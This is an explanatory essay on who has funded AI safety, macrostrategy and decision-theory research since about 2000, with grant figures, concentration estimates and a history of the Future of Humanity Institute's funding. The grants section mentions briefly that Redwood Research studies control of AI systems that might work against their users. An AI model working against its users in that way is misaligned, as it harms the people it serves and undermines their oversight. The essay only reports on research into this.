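# Philanthropic funding of AI safety and macrostrategy research: the major donors and their influence

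## What is funded, who gives, and how a donor can affect research

Since about 2000, a small number of rich people, most of whom made their money in software or on the internet, have paid for much of the research on three related subjects: humanity's long-term prospects, the theory of rational choice, and the safety of advanced artificial intelligence. The work began in a few small institutes and later spread to universities, independent laboratories and government bodies. For years researchers in these subjects had few places to apply for money, so donors may have influenced what those researchers studied.

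### What the money pays for

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems. The other subjects overlap with it but also cover separate questions.

Macrostrategy is research on how present actions affect humanity's very long-term prospects, and on which considerations should decide priorities. Its first academic centre was the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed at Oxford from 2005 until it closed in 2024. A typical question is whether humanity should hurry to settle other stars or first make sure that it survives. Bostrom addressed this in a 2003 paper that Sandberg (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, counts as foundational. He argued that survival matters far more than speed if the aim is to maximise the total number of good lives and the reachable universe could support an enormous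 number of them. Each year of delay loses some of those lives, but if the universe's resources stay usable for a billion years, a delay of ten million years loses only about one per cent of the total. A one-percentage-point rise in the risk of extinction would reduce the expected total by roughly as much. Bostrom calls a point that overturns a plan in this way a "crucial consideration". FHI's *Macrostrategy Research Group* page also lists population ethics, game theory and the puzzle of why nobody has found aliens. *Macrostrategy research*, a career advice page by the charity 80,000 Hours, argues that the work is needed because people have probably not yet identified every important problem, or ranked the known ones well. 80,000 Hours is part of effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good with a given amount of money or time.

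Decision theory is the study of what it is rational to choose, including when others predict or copy one's choice. In one example, a player and a twin who reasons exactly as she does each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 3 and the other receives nothing. Causal decision theory ranks actions by their effects. The player's choice cannot affect her twin's, and defecting earns her one more whatever the twin does, so she defects. The twin reasons the same way, and each receives 1. Evidential decision theory treats her choice as evidence of the twin's, so she cooperates and each receives 2. In *Functional Decision Theory* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares propose that she choose as if she were setting the output of the reasoning both twins share, which also leads her to cooperate. They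 acknowledge that cooperating with a twin is not new, and argue for their theory on the grounds that it handles both this problem and others. In one of these, a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if she predicts that he will pay her once he is safe. They argue that both older theories fail in this case.

Agent foundations is mathematical research on idealised reasoners, covering decision theory, reasoning about unproved logical statements, and self-reference. Most of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian charity founded in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence and renamed in 2013. One question in the field is how a machine could trust a more capable successor that it builds. The machine cannot check every action in advance, because a successor it could fully predict would be no smarter than itself. It could instead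 try to reason that its own thinking is sound, that the successor thinks in a similar way, and that the successor's thinking is therefore sound too. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) explain in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that results going back to Kurt Gödel are an obstacle to this argument. A consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so it cannot prove that a successor using the same system is sound.

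Soares and Fallenstein also say they chose problems that people could start making progress on right away, that concerned safety in particular, that could not safely be left to an AI system, and that few others were working on. They left out program verification, though they thought it crucial, because an active community already studied it. An agenda that leaves out topics others already study will mostly contain topics that ordinary funders do not yet support.

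### Why universities and research councils seldom paid

Sandberg writes that academic funders prefer research with high prestige, a track record, a clear target and a disciplinary home, and that FHI began with none of these. He worked there and warns that his history is not unbiased, but a study of Australian grant proposals is consistent with his account. Lindell Bromham and colleagues, whose study Nature Asia summarised in 2016, examined 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council and found that proposals combining more distant disciplines were less likely to be funded, whatever the year or main field. This correlation does not show whether reviewers were prejudiced or the broader proposals were weaker. Either way, FHI would have started at a disadvantage because it mixed philosophy, mathematics, computer science and economics.

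FHI also received some public money. Its first major project, from 2006 to 2008, was a study of the ethics of human enhancement for the European Union. The staff tried to deliver what the contract required while keeping time for the questions they cared about, but Sandberg recalls that they sometimes had to work on less relevant topics to pay the bills. Research councils have priorities too, and in the early years researchers who didn't follow a donor's preferences usually had to follow a council's or go without a post.

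Governments have since begun to fund this research too. *Math for AI safety* (2026) lists four grantmakers for mathematicians who want to start in AI safety: three private funders (Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Cooperative AI Foundation) and one public body, the UK's AI Security Institute.

### The main donors

The list runs roughly in the order in which the donors began to support this research.

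- James Martin, from 2005. He wrote textbooks on computing and built a consultancy on them.
- Peter Thiel, from about 2006. He co-founded the payments company PayPal and was an early investor in Facebook.
- Jaan Tallinn, from about 2010. He co-founded Skype, the internet telephone service.
- Elon Musk, from 2015. His fortune comes from PayPal, the car maker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX.
- Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, from 2015. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and then Asana, a software company; Tuna, his wife, is a former reporter who, by Observer's account, became a driving force behind their giving.
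- Vitalik Buterin, from 2017. He co-created Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, and holds some of its currency.
- Sam Bankman-Fried, in 2021 and 2022. He ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which collapsed in November 2022, and later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.
- Eric Schmidt, from 2022, with his wife Wendy. He was chief executive of Google.
- Founders and staff of AI companies, increasingly from 2026. Their wealth is mostly shares in their employers.

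Much of the money in the last entry has not arrived yet. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away most of their equity, but many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. The OpenAI Foundation lists technical work on reducing AI's risks among its first three programmes.

### How the money travels

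In a direct gift the donor picks the recipient and pays. Many donors instead set up a foundation, a charity that holds their money and makes grants over many years. Some also rely on a donor adviser, who studies possible grants and recommends some of them. Moskovitz and Tuna use both: their foundation, Good Ventures, holds and pays out the money, while Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025, does the research and makes the recommendations. A pooled fund combines the contributions of several donors and leaves the allocation to specialists. Coefficient Giving now runs such funds for subjects including AI safety and invites other wealthy donors to join them, as Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* describes. (Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.)

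Regranting means giving a budget to another person or body, who chooses the recipients. Musk's 2015 gift went to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, as ABC News reported. The institute then held a grant competition, and researchers at FHI were among the winners. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) has organised grant rounds since 2019, chiefly for Tallinn, and asks several evaluators to judge the applicants. In such cases the donor may never have read the proposal, and part of the influence on research comes from advisers and evaluators.

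Some ways of giving also hide the recipient. With a donor-advised fund, the donor puts money in an account at a sponsoring charity, takes the tax deduction at once, and recommends grants later. The foundation of Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, sent about two thirds of its 2024 grants to a donor-advised fund, and Observer notes that the fund's public filings do not reveal where the money finally went. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts for its employees' giving, so some of the newest money may be hard for outsiders to trace.

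The terms of a grant matter as much as its route. A recipient may spend general support as it sees fit, but a restricted grant pays for a named project. FHI once took money from Amlin, a reinsurance company, to study the risks that arise when a whole industry relies on the same catastrophe models. Sandberg thought the work useful but not a natural fit, and concluded from FHI's history that long-term money with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum. A donor who gives general support still has influence, because the donor has seen the agenda before paying and can decline to renew. Restrictions also bind less than they appear to, because an institute that receives a restricted grant for a project it would have run anyway can move its own money to something else.

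### The counterfactual problem

A donor can fund research without changing it. Suppose a mathematician on a university salary has decided to spend three years studying how to reason about unproved statements, and a donor who likes the plan takes over her salary. The accounts would then show private money going to agent foundations, and she would thank the donor in her papers, but she would write exactly what she would have written without the donation.

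The counterfactual effect of a grant is the difference between what happened with it and what would have happened without it, so it depends on what she would otherwise have done. If she was about to leave for a software company, the donor has kept a line of research going. If she had planned to work on medical statistics, the donor has drawn her to a new topic. And if the university uses the salary it saved to hire a second mathematician, the effect of the gift falls on someone the donor has never met. The grant record would be the same in all three cases, and nobody can observe what would have happened without the grant.

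Economists estimate the effect of a grant by comparing applicants who narrowly won with applicants who narrowly lost. In *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity*, Jacob and Lefgren (2007) compared applicants to the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000 in this way. A standard research grant led to about one additional publication over five years, an increase of 7 per cent. Such a grant was worth roughly $1.7 million, according to the later version of the paper (Jacob and Lefgren 2011). They suggest that the effect was so small partly because losing applicants found money elsewhere. If so, a grant should matter more where applicants have almost no other source of money, as in early macrostrategy. The same comparison is hard to make for private donors because they seldom publish the applications they turn down.

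Agreement between a donor and a researcher is weak evidence that the donor influenced the research, because the researcher's ideas may have come first and helped to attract the money, as they did at FHI. Sandberg describes Open Philanthropy as a foundation already aligned with FHI's mission, and he dates a large rise in FHI's income to the success of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

### Five ways to affect research

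A donor can choose which existing agendas survive, draw researchers to new topics, enlarge the field, leave topics unfunded, or make researchers cautious about what they say. Showing each of these effects requires different evidence.

To show that a donor chose which agendas survived, a researcher would want an agenda older than the money, a rival of similar standing that sought support and failed to get it, and a drop in output when payments stopped. An agenda's decline alone does not show that a donor caused it. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports that agent foundations fell from 17.6 per cent of AI safety papers in 2020 to 0.6 per cent in 2025, while work on attacking and constraining models grew. It links this shift to the field's turn towards large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Donors may have hastened that turn or merely followed it. The share could also have fallen without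 any drop in the number of agent foundations papers if the field as a whole had grown about 29-fold.

Drawing researchers to new topics is the effect of funding that economists have measured best. In *Scientist led or mission oriented*, Myers (2019) studied NIH competitions that set aside $2–3 million for a narrow subject. He compared scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances of winning differed because of unrelated budget limits. The winners published more, and their papers moved closer to the competition's subject, but both effects faded after four to five years. He estimated that a scientist would need to expect roughly $4 million before changing the direction of her work by 30 per cent, a common change in his data. According to the abstract of *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers 2020), targeted grants may still repay their extra cost because more productive scientists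 pursue them. The NIH figures are probably a poor guide to the price of drawing researchers into AI safety, since a philosopher or a young programmer may move for much less than a biomedical researcher with a laboratory and long specialised training to give up, but the study's design is the right one to copy.

A donor enlarges the field by drawing in people who would otherwise have done something else. Counts of staff and new organisations give some evidence of this, but they include people who would have entered anyway, and a subject as prominent as AI attracts many of them. The later careers of applicants whom training programmes narrowly rejected would be better evidence. Growth can also unintentionally change the research agenda if newcomers prefer different problems than existing researchers do.

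Topics that donors leave unfunded are harder to study because there is little to count. *Undone Science* (Frickel, Gibbon and colleagues, 2010) uses its title phrase for research that is unfunded, incomplete or ignored but that social movements or civil society groups think deserves attention. Good evidence of a funding gap would include rejected proposals and accounts from researchers who can name a project they dropped for lack of money. Without such evidence, a gap may only mean that nobody had a promising idea. A study also has to cover every funder, because a topic missing from Open Philanthropy's list could be well supported by someone else. ABC News found in 2023, for example, that the Ford, MacArthur and Rockefeller foundations, whose wealth does not come from the technology industry, were paying for research on racial bias and other present harms of AI.

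Caution is the hardest kind of donor influence to detect, because a researcher who avoids offending a funder leaves no record of it. Confidential interviews and surveys can reveal it, as can comparisons of early drafts with published papers. For *The Chilling Effect*, Kempner (2008) interviewed 30 and surveyed 82 scientists whose NIH grants critics had publicly attacked as a waste of taxpayers' money. The NIH defended every grant and withdrew none. Even so, about half of her sample said that they now removed potentially controversial words from their applications, a quarter had dropped whole topics, and four had moved to more secure jobs. These proportions do not carry over to people who depend on a private donor, because the pressure was political and all of these scientists had been attacked themselves. But none of them had lost any money, so the absence of threats or cancelled grants is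 poor evidence that researchers feel free to speak.

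## What the grant records show about who paid for what

Most public information about this money comes from the funders. Coefficient Giving, SFF and several smaller funds publish lists of their grants. American charities also file yearly tax returns that name the organisations they paid, though usually not the individuals who gave them the money. In August 2026 Manifund, a website where donors choose among publicly posted proposals, combined these sources in a searchable database called Trace. By 1 November Trace held more than 4,900 grants worth $3.5 billion, according to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a regularly updated digest. The total is only a rough guide to spending on AI safety. Manifund warns that an AI assigned most of the subject tags and that its staff guessed the totals for funders that report nothing. *Announcing Trace* says the database also includes many animal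 welfare grants, because they came in the same files.

### Small private gifts, then ten million dollars from Musk

The records are thinnest for the early years. Campos and Schiff describe the first funding as modest gifts from a small group of private donors and name Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor (*The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*). Annual totals are available from 2014. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) adds up the budgets of organisations explicitly trying to reduce the risk of a superintelligent machine destroying humanity's future. In 2014 they spent $1.75 million, about half on macrostrategy at FHI and half on MIRI's mathematical programme.

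Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million in January 2015, nearly six times what the whole field had spent the year before. The institute ran an open competition, received almost 300 applications, and in July promised about $7 million to 37 projects. Open Philanthropy provided some of that money.

The money reached researchers slowly, because universities take months to process a grant. The Centre for Effective Altruism assumed that the winners spent nothing in 2015, 37 per cent in 2016, 31 per cent in 2017 and the rest later. On that schedule, they would have spent about $2.6 million of the $7 million in 2016, or two fifths of the $6.56 million that the Centre counted for the year. A chart of gifts would show a spike in 2015, but the Centre's chart of spending rises smoothly, from $3.28 million in 2015 to a forecast of $10.5 million for 2017. Both are correct, and many disagreements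 about how much money the field received in a given year arise because some people count grants when they are promised and others count them when they are spent.

The round also changed who did the work. By 2016 more than 50 organisations had AI safety programmes, and most of the money for academic technical research came through the institute. Total spending doubled that year, while budgets for AI strategy, the category closest to macrostrategy, grew by about 20 per cent. The Centre thought technical work grew faster because people knew more about how to train and recruit for it. Musk and Open Philanthropy also paid for a strategy centre at FHI through the same institute.

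### Open Philanthropy becomes the largest funder

In March 2017 Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI, then a non-profit laboratory, $30 million over three years. The grant was almost three times the Centre's forecast for the whole field's spending in 2017. From then on Open Philanthropy was the largest funder in most years. By the end of 2024 its public list contained about $336 million of AI safety grants, roughly 12 per cent of its giving to all causes. The median AI safety grant was about $257,000 and the average about $1.67 million, so a small number of large grants made up most of the money.

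Its yearly totals jump about for an accounting reason. Open Philanthropy lists a grant under the year in which it approves it, so all of an $11 million grant to a Berkeley research centre, meant to last five years, appears in 2021. The list shows about $73 million for AI safety in 2022 and $46 million in 2023. SFF gave the field about $30 million in 2023, so on public figures Tallinn's fund was then a serious second source. (The FTX Future Fund had been another in 2022, until its money vanished.)

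Such counts can be far off, as the figures for 2024 show. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a widely used compilation by Stephen McAleese, put Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants that year at $63.6 million. *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), by Coefficient Giving, puts them at $168 million. The larger figure covers technical safety, security and "fieldbuilding" (training, events and career support), some of which a stricter definition would exclude. Missing or late entries in the public list probably explain some of the gap too. For SFF, McAleese counted $19.86 million in 2024 across all subjects, while SFF's own chart shows $41 million. Comparing an outsider's count for 2023 with a funder's own total for 2025 will therefore overstate growth.

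### Buterin's cryptocurrency gift

In 2021 Vitalik Buterin gave the Future of Life Institute cryptocurrency with a market value of about $665 million. It is the largest single gift in this history, but it hardly appears in the yearly totals. At face value, it is twice what Open Philanthropy had given to AI safety up to 2024.

The face value is the number of coins multiplied by the most recent sale price. The coin was Shiba Inu, which began as an internet joke, and a charity that sells a large share of such a currency drives down the price. If a charity sold a $100 million holding in ten equal lots, and each sale lowered the price by a tenth, it would collect $10 million for the first lot, $9 million for the second, $8.1 million for the third, and about $65 million in all. The price can also move for unrelated reasons before the charity finishes selling.

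A reader of McAleese's overview guessed that the institute might get $300 million from the gift and spread it over ten years. Even half the gift's announced value would roughly equal Open Philanthropy's AI safety giving up to 2024.

Little of the gift has gone out as grants. The institute lists eight grants for 2025, totalling $7.08 million, or about 1 per cent of the gift's announced value. It also spends money on its own staff and campaigns. But for a researcher looking for a salary, the institute was a smaller funder in 2025 than Schmidt Sciences.

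### The growth of 2025 and 2026

The table gives annual totals in millions of dollars. The 2025 and 2026 figures come from Manifund's bulletin of 1 November 2026, and earlier figures come from the funders themselves, except where noted in the last column. A dash marks a year without a usable figure.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (expected) | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
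| Coefficient Giving | 46 | 168 | 409 | 1,000 | 2023 is an outside count of public grants |
| OpenAI Foundation | – | – | 0 | 250 | A guess from the foundation's announcements |
| Longview Philanthropy | – | – | 60 | 200 | Money that it directs for other donors |
| Macroscopic | – | – | 30 | 100 | 2026 is a ceiling for all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | – | – | – | 100 | A fundraising target |
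| SFF | 33 | 41 | 35 | 64 | All causes; 2026 is the main round only |
| Lightcone Commons | – | – | 0 | 45 | First grant round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | – | – | 15 | 40 | Mostly estimates |
| Schmidt Sciences | – | – | 10 | 20 | 2026 is an estimate |
| BlueDot Impact | – | – | 0 | 11 | Small grants to people and new projects |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | – | – | – | 10 | Estimated share of a pledge lasting several years |
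| Manifund | – | – | 6 | 8 | Gifts through its website |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1.2 | 4 | 2026 is its successor |

Coefficient Giving's entry for 2025 adds the public lists of two of its funds, with $324.3 million for AI and $85 million from a fund for catastrophic risks more generally. Coefficient puts its technical safety, security and fieldbuilding work that year at $351 million. For 2026, the bulletin describes the $1 billion as an allocation to catastrophic risks. Coefficient expects to commit more than that to AI alone, and counts biosecurity separately, at over $150 million so far. In August 2026 it committed $352 million to AI work, as much as in all of 2025. Coefficient's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports a little over $1 billion for all causes in 2025, including global health and farm animals.

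A commitment can take years to turn into research. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant is $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment laboratory. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* says $108 million is firm and the other $52 million depends on how well the laboratory hires and how much computing it needs. Coefficient also promised more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, which studies how to keep control of AI systems that might work against their users, and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, which measures AI progress. These three grants make up nearly $300 million of the 2026 commitments, and the recipients will spend much of it in 2027 or later.

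The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expects to distribute $63.64 million from its 2026 main round, after forecasting $14–28 million. SFF lists Tallinn as the only source of its 2025 grants. In 2026, Tallinn funded $34.10 million of the recommended grants, about what SFF had recommended in all of 2025, and Moskovitz funded $29.03 million. Nearly all the increase over 2025 therefore came from Moskovitz, whose fortune already supplied most of Coefficient's money.

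The other large entries are less certain. Longview, which advises wealthy donors, reported directing over $60 million in 2025 in one place and over $75 million in another, though the second figure also covers nuclear weapons and other causes. An earlier note, Longview Philanthropy's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*, gives over $50 million. The $200 million for 2026 was a target in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down. In July, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) had estimated about $350 million by doubling Longview's reported growth over half a year.

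Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, plans to give "up to $100m" across all its subjects, including animal welfare. Astralis, which concentrates on Europe and Asia, had raised over $60 million by August and hoped to reach $100 million by the end of the year, but these figures are for money raised, not granted. The 2025 entry for Schmidt Sciences is firmer because the foundation announced the programme, which provides at least $10 million for 27 academic projects.

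The field grew in 2026 mostly because its existing donors gave more, and little of the growth came from people won over by recent news about AI. The July edition of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* points out that all the big funders except the OpenAI Foundation had been in the field for a long time. Some newer money has appeared since. In September the German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years.

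### How concentrated the funding is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index. They express each participant's share as a percentage, square it, and add up the squares:

$$H = \sum_i s_i^2$$

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures concentration by adding up the squares of each funder's percentage share, so large shares count for much more than small ones. The index is 10,000 when one funder provides all the money and 100 when a hundred funders provide equal amounts. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

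The eight funders with a positive figure for 2025 gave $566.2 million. Coefficient gave $409 million of that, or 72.2 per cent, Longview gave 10.6 per cent, SFF gave 6.2 per cent, and the other five gave the rest. Squaring each funder's percentage share and adding the results gives a concentration index of about 5,400. This is the concentration that about 1.9 equal funders would produce (10,000 divided by the index). Using Coefficient's own figure of $351 million lowers its share to 69 per cent and the index to about 5,000, so the choice of figure makes little difference.

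The expected total for 2026 is $1,852 million from thirteen funders. Coefficient's share falls to 54 per cent and the index to about 3,300, equivalent to three equal funders. The 2025 column mostly contains grants that funders have made, while the 2026 column mixes grants with targets, ceilings and guesses, so these falls are weak evidence that the field has become much less dependent on one source. Much of the apparent change comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which had not published a list of its AI safety grants by 1 November. Without its $250 million, Coefficient's share would be 62 per cent and the index about 4,200. If the bulletin's label is right and Coefficient's $1 billion includes the $150 million for biosecurity, its AI share would be about 50 per cent. Astralis was already making grants in 2025 but has no entry for that year, so the 2025 index is slightly too high.

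Some money also appears twice in the records. Coefficient gave BlueDot a three-year, $25.6 million grant, and BlueDot now makes grants of its own. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund sent $1.75 million through Manifund in 2025. Lightcone Commons, a new grant round in which several evaluators advise several donors, draws on Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund. These overlaps are small next to $1.85 billion, but they make the funding look more dispersed than it is.

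Links between funders matter more to a single organisation. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names five principal supporters of this Californian research group and presents their number as a source of independence. One is Coefficient, another is a policy centre at Georgetown University that Open Philanthropy has supported, and a third is SFF, through which Moskovitz paid for $771,000 of FAR.AI's 2026 grant. If one of these donors lost interest in FAR.AI's research, several of its funding sources could shrink together. Resolution's dependence is more direct, since Coefficient is its only initial funder.

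Coefficient acknowledges the imbalance in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025), published when it was still called Open Philanthropy. It describes itself and Good Ventures as a "concentrated share" of the field's philanthropy and hopes that others will correct its blind spots. But it was also advising more than 20 other donors on AI safety at the time, so its judgement may influence grants beyond those it funds.

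### What the records miss

Coefficient's public database omits some of its largest grants. As of 1 November 2026, it did not include the $160 million for Resolution, the $70 million for Redwood, or the $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up. The two relevant fund lists showed $286.9 million for 2026, less than Coefficient says it committed in August alone. A calculation based on those lists and the other funders' unadjusted forecasts would put Coefficient's share for 2026 at 25 per cent instead of 54 per cent.

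Entries also change after publication. In the second half of September, the 2025 total for Coefficient's catastrophic risks fund dropped from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff had redated or reclassified some grants. SFF cut its 2026 total by $1.4 million within two weeks of announcing it, and withdrew one recommendation. Small funds' records also have gaps. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists 700 grants worth $30.6 million, while EA Funds, which ran the fund, counts over 820 worth just under $35 million.

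An anonymous donor gave MIRI $15.6 million in cryptocurrency in 2021, and two more promised Lightcone Commons at least $5 million between them. It is hard to tell how concentrated the field's funding is without knowing who they are, because they could be donors already on the list or additional independent sources.

Some totals of AI safety funding include what companies spend on their own safety researchers, which is not philanthropy. The Centre for Effective Altruism assumed $300,000 for each such researcher in 2016. By its estimates, a researcher who moved from a thinly funded non-profit to OpenAI would add roughly ten times as much to measured spending as before, while perhaps doing the same research.

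One comparison suggests that the lists could miss much of the funding. Coefficient Giving estimated that philanthropists gave $9–15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety, but the 2024 entries in the table add up to only about $215 million. If the higher totals are right, Coefficient supplied between a fifth and two fifths of the money that year, and the field was far less concentrated than the table suggests. This is weaker evidence than the lists, because the ratio is rounded and comes from an article meant to attract donors, and Coefficient did not list the grants behind it. Still, the 72 per cent figure is better read as Coefficient's share of giving by the known large funders than as its share of all the money.

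### How little went to macrostrategy and decision theory

None of the large funders publishes a total for either subject. SFF's list offers a starting point because it itemises even small grants. Five recipients in its 2026 main round work largely on agent foundations or decision theory:

- Dovetail, an agent foundations research group: $1,019,000
- The Eisenstat Research Program, at MIRI: $500,000
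- The Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between AI systems: $362,000
- James Payor, for research on the foundations of formal verification: $207,000
- The technical research programme of the Agent Foundations Field Network: $203,000

That is about $2.3 million, or 3.6 per cent of the $63.13 million that SFF recommended. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI models can do, received $2.2 million alone. Nineteen groups that work mainly on law, policy or campaigning received about $12.7 million, a fifth of the round. Most of the rest went to technical safety, computer security and training, with some for causes outside AI such as slowing ageing. These categories are approximate because the Center on Long-Term Risk does more than decision theory and some general alignment groups employ one or two theorists.

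Moskovitz paid for 85 per cent of that $2.3 million. He contributed through SFF's process, in which SFF's evaluators chose the grants, instead of through Coefficient. A list of Coefficient's grants alone would therefore be a poor guide to which theoretical work his fortune supports.

Macrostrategy grants are even harder to find. The individuals who regrant money through Manifund have distributed $5.1 million, and their largest listed grant, $200,000, went to Forethought, a macrostrategy group. SFF lists $1.3 million for the AI Futures Project, which writes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop. Some would classify that work as macrostrategy and others as AI forecasting, and the macrostrategy total is so small that the choice changes it substantially.

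Theorists' share of funding is probably lower across all funders than at SFF. The big grants Coefficient has announced went to alignment research, control methods and the measurement of AI progress. Even if theorists received $23 million, about ten times what SFF gave them, that would be 1.2 per cent of the $1.85 billion expected for 2026. If every other funder matched SFF's 3.6 per cent, the total would be $67 million, which looks like a generous upper limit. The main uncertainty is how to classify Resolution, which plans to use AI to speed up alignment theory. If a tenth of its firm grant went to problems that MIRI would recognise as its own, that $10.8 million would be nearly five times what SFF gave theorists.

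In 2014, FHI's macrostrategy and MIRI's mathematics made up nearly the whole field, on $1.75 million. By 2026, the grants that outsiders can identify for such work totaled somewhat more than that, not adjusted for inflation, while the field as a whole had about a thousand times the money. Donors put nearly all of the new money into other work, mostly without cutting what they gave to these subjects.

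## Macrostrategy at universities: the Future of Humanity Institute and its successors

During its nineteen years, FHI was funded by a wealthy man's gift to Oxford, public research contracts, an agreement with an insurer, small private donations and very large grants from a foundation. Its director, university and stated mission stayed much the same throughout, which makes it a good case for comparing how different kinds of funding affect a research group. However, AI also advanced a great deal in those years, and this would probably have changed the group's work regardless of its funding.

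### James Martin's gift

In 2005 James Martin gave Oxford more than £70 million, then the largest gift in the university's history. Bostrom was a postdoctoral fellow in the Faculty of Philosophy at the time. According to *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*, by the journalist Ough, Bostrom learned from another philosopher that Martin planned to pay for research about the future, and made his case to the university's development office. A small part of the gift then funded a few people for three years.

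Bostrom chose his subject before Martin funded him. By 2001 he was already writing about existential risks, meaning dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Martin thought of this as a "make or break century", so the two men agreed before the gift was made. The gift paid for posts at Oxford to study the subject. Someone else might have funded similar posts later, but Cambridge's comparable centre opened only in 2012.

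The money passed through the James Martin 21st Century School, now the Oxford Martin School, which had its own priorities. Within the School, FHI's role was to look for long-term problems while the other institutes worked on narrower ones. Sandberg recalls that the School also pressed researchers to explain how their findings could change the world, and supported policy outreach when they could. In 2011 it gave FHI a second round of funding to study the effects of future technology. The best-known result was Carl Frey and Michael Osborne's estimate that 47 per cent of jobs may be at risk from automation. This work was not closely related to macrostrategy, and it continued in a separate Martin School programme on employment.

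### Contracts and freer money

The table lists FHI's main sources of income and the work they funded. The amounts come from Sandberg's history, which gives no figure for the European Union project.

| Funder | Period | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Martin School | 2006–12 | £1.3 million | Starting and running the institute |
| European Union | 2006–08 | – | Ethics of human enhancement |
| Martin School | 2012–14 | £1.2 million | Effects of future technology |
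| Amlin | 2013–16 | £0.9 million | Systemic risk in insurance |
| Private individuals | Before 2016 | £760,000 | Various donations |
| Future of Life Institute | 2015 | $1.8 million | AI research |
| European Research Council | After 2014 | €2 million | Decisions under deep uncertainty |
| Open Philanthropy | 2017 | £1.6 million | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | 2018 | Up to £13.3 million | AI, biosecurity, macrostrategy and training |

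Sandberg calculates that between 2005 and 2016 the Martin School supplied 60 per cent of FHI's funding, Amlin 20 per cent and private donors 20 per cent. Those shares total 100 per cent but omit the European money and the 2015 AI grants, so they somewhat overstate FHI's dependence on its founding donor.

Early staff blamed the contracts for diverting their research. One wrote, in an online comment that Sandberg reproduces, that without private donations "we have to chase academic funding pots" and do less relevant work. The writer had a motive for blaming the contracts, having worried that potential donors would hold the less relevant papers against FHI. But Sandberg makes the same complaint in his own history, which he published when FHI was closing and no longer needed to raise money.

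The complaint was about the relevance of FHI's work, not the quantity. With three salaried researchers besides Bostrom, FHI produced 40 journal papers, 43 other articles and chapters, and 5 books between November 2005 and July 2007. Sandberg thinks a fair number of these may have served the grants more than the mission. Sorting the publications by funder would be a simple way to test this. FHI also faced pressure from the university, because outside faculty members sat on its appointment panels and it had to hire people whose work other academics would recognise.

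The enhancement project was closer to FHI's own interests than the complaint implies. Bostrom had co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, as Ough (2025) notes in *The Anti-Catastrophe League*. FHI said on its first website that it would study how technology might change human beings. The European Union was therefore funding work on a subject Bostrom already cared about. FHI continued this work for about two years after the contract ended, then moved on because it had come to think other subjects mattered more.

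Amlin more clearly chose the topic it funded. The company came to FHI worried about shared catastrophe models, and the collaboration ended in 2015 with a method for scoring the risk. The work never suited FHI well, and FHI later handed it to a collaboration with another Oxford institute. A photograph of the team from January 2014 shows Bostrom, Sandberg and Stuart Armstrong, whom FHI had hired to work on AI safety. The contract took up some of their time, but may also have helped keep them employed while they worked on other things.

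Some public money funded work close to the centre of macrostrategy. The European Research Council's €2 million grant to FHI paid for a study of how to make decisions when nobody knows the probabilities, and whether anything works better than the precautionary principle of avoiding an action until it is known to be safe. But FHI won the grant only after Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had made the institute well known, so the award is poor evidence that the Council would have supported such work in 2005.

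Open Philanthropy's money differed from FHI's earlier funding mainly in scale. The 2018 grant alone could have been worth more than three times the roughly £4.2 million that FHI received from the Martin School, Amlin and individuals in its first decade. Sandberg describes the funding as unrestricted and says that it let staff form their own subgroups and run them as they liked. One group worked on biosecurity and another on how to value populations of different sizes. A third, run jointly with the Centre for Effective Altruism, studied how governments should set priorities and handle new technological risks.

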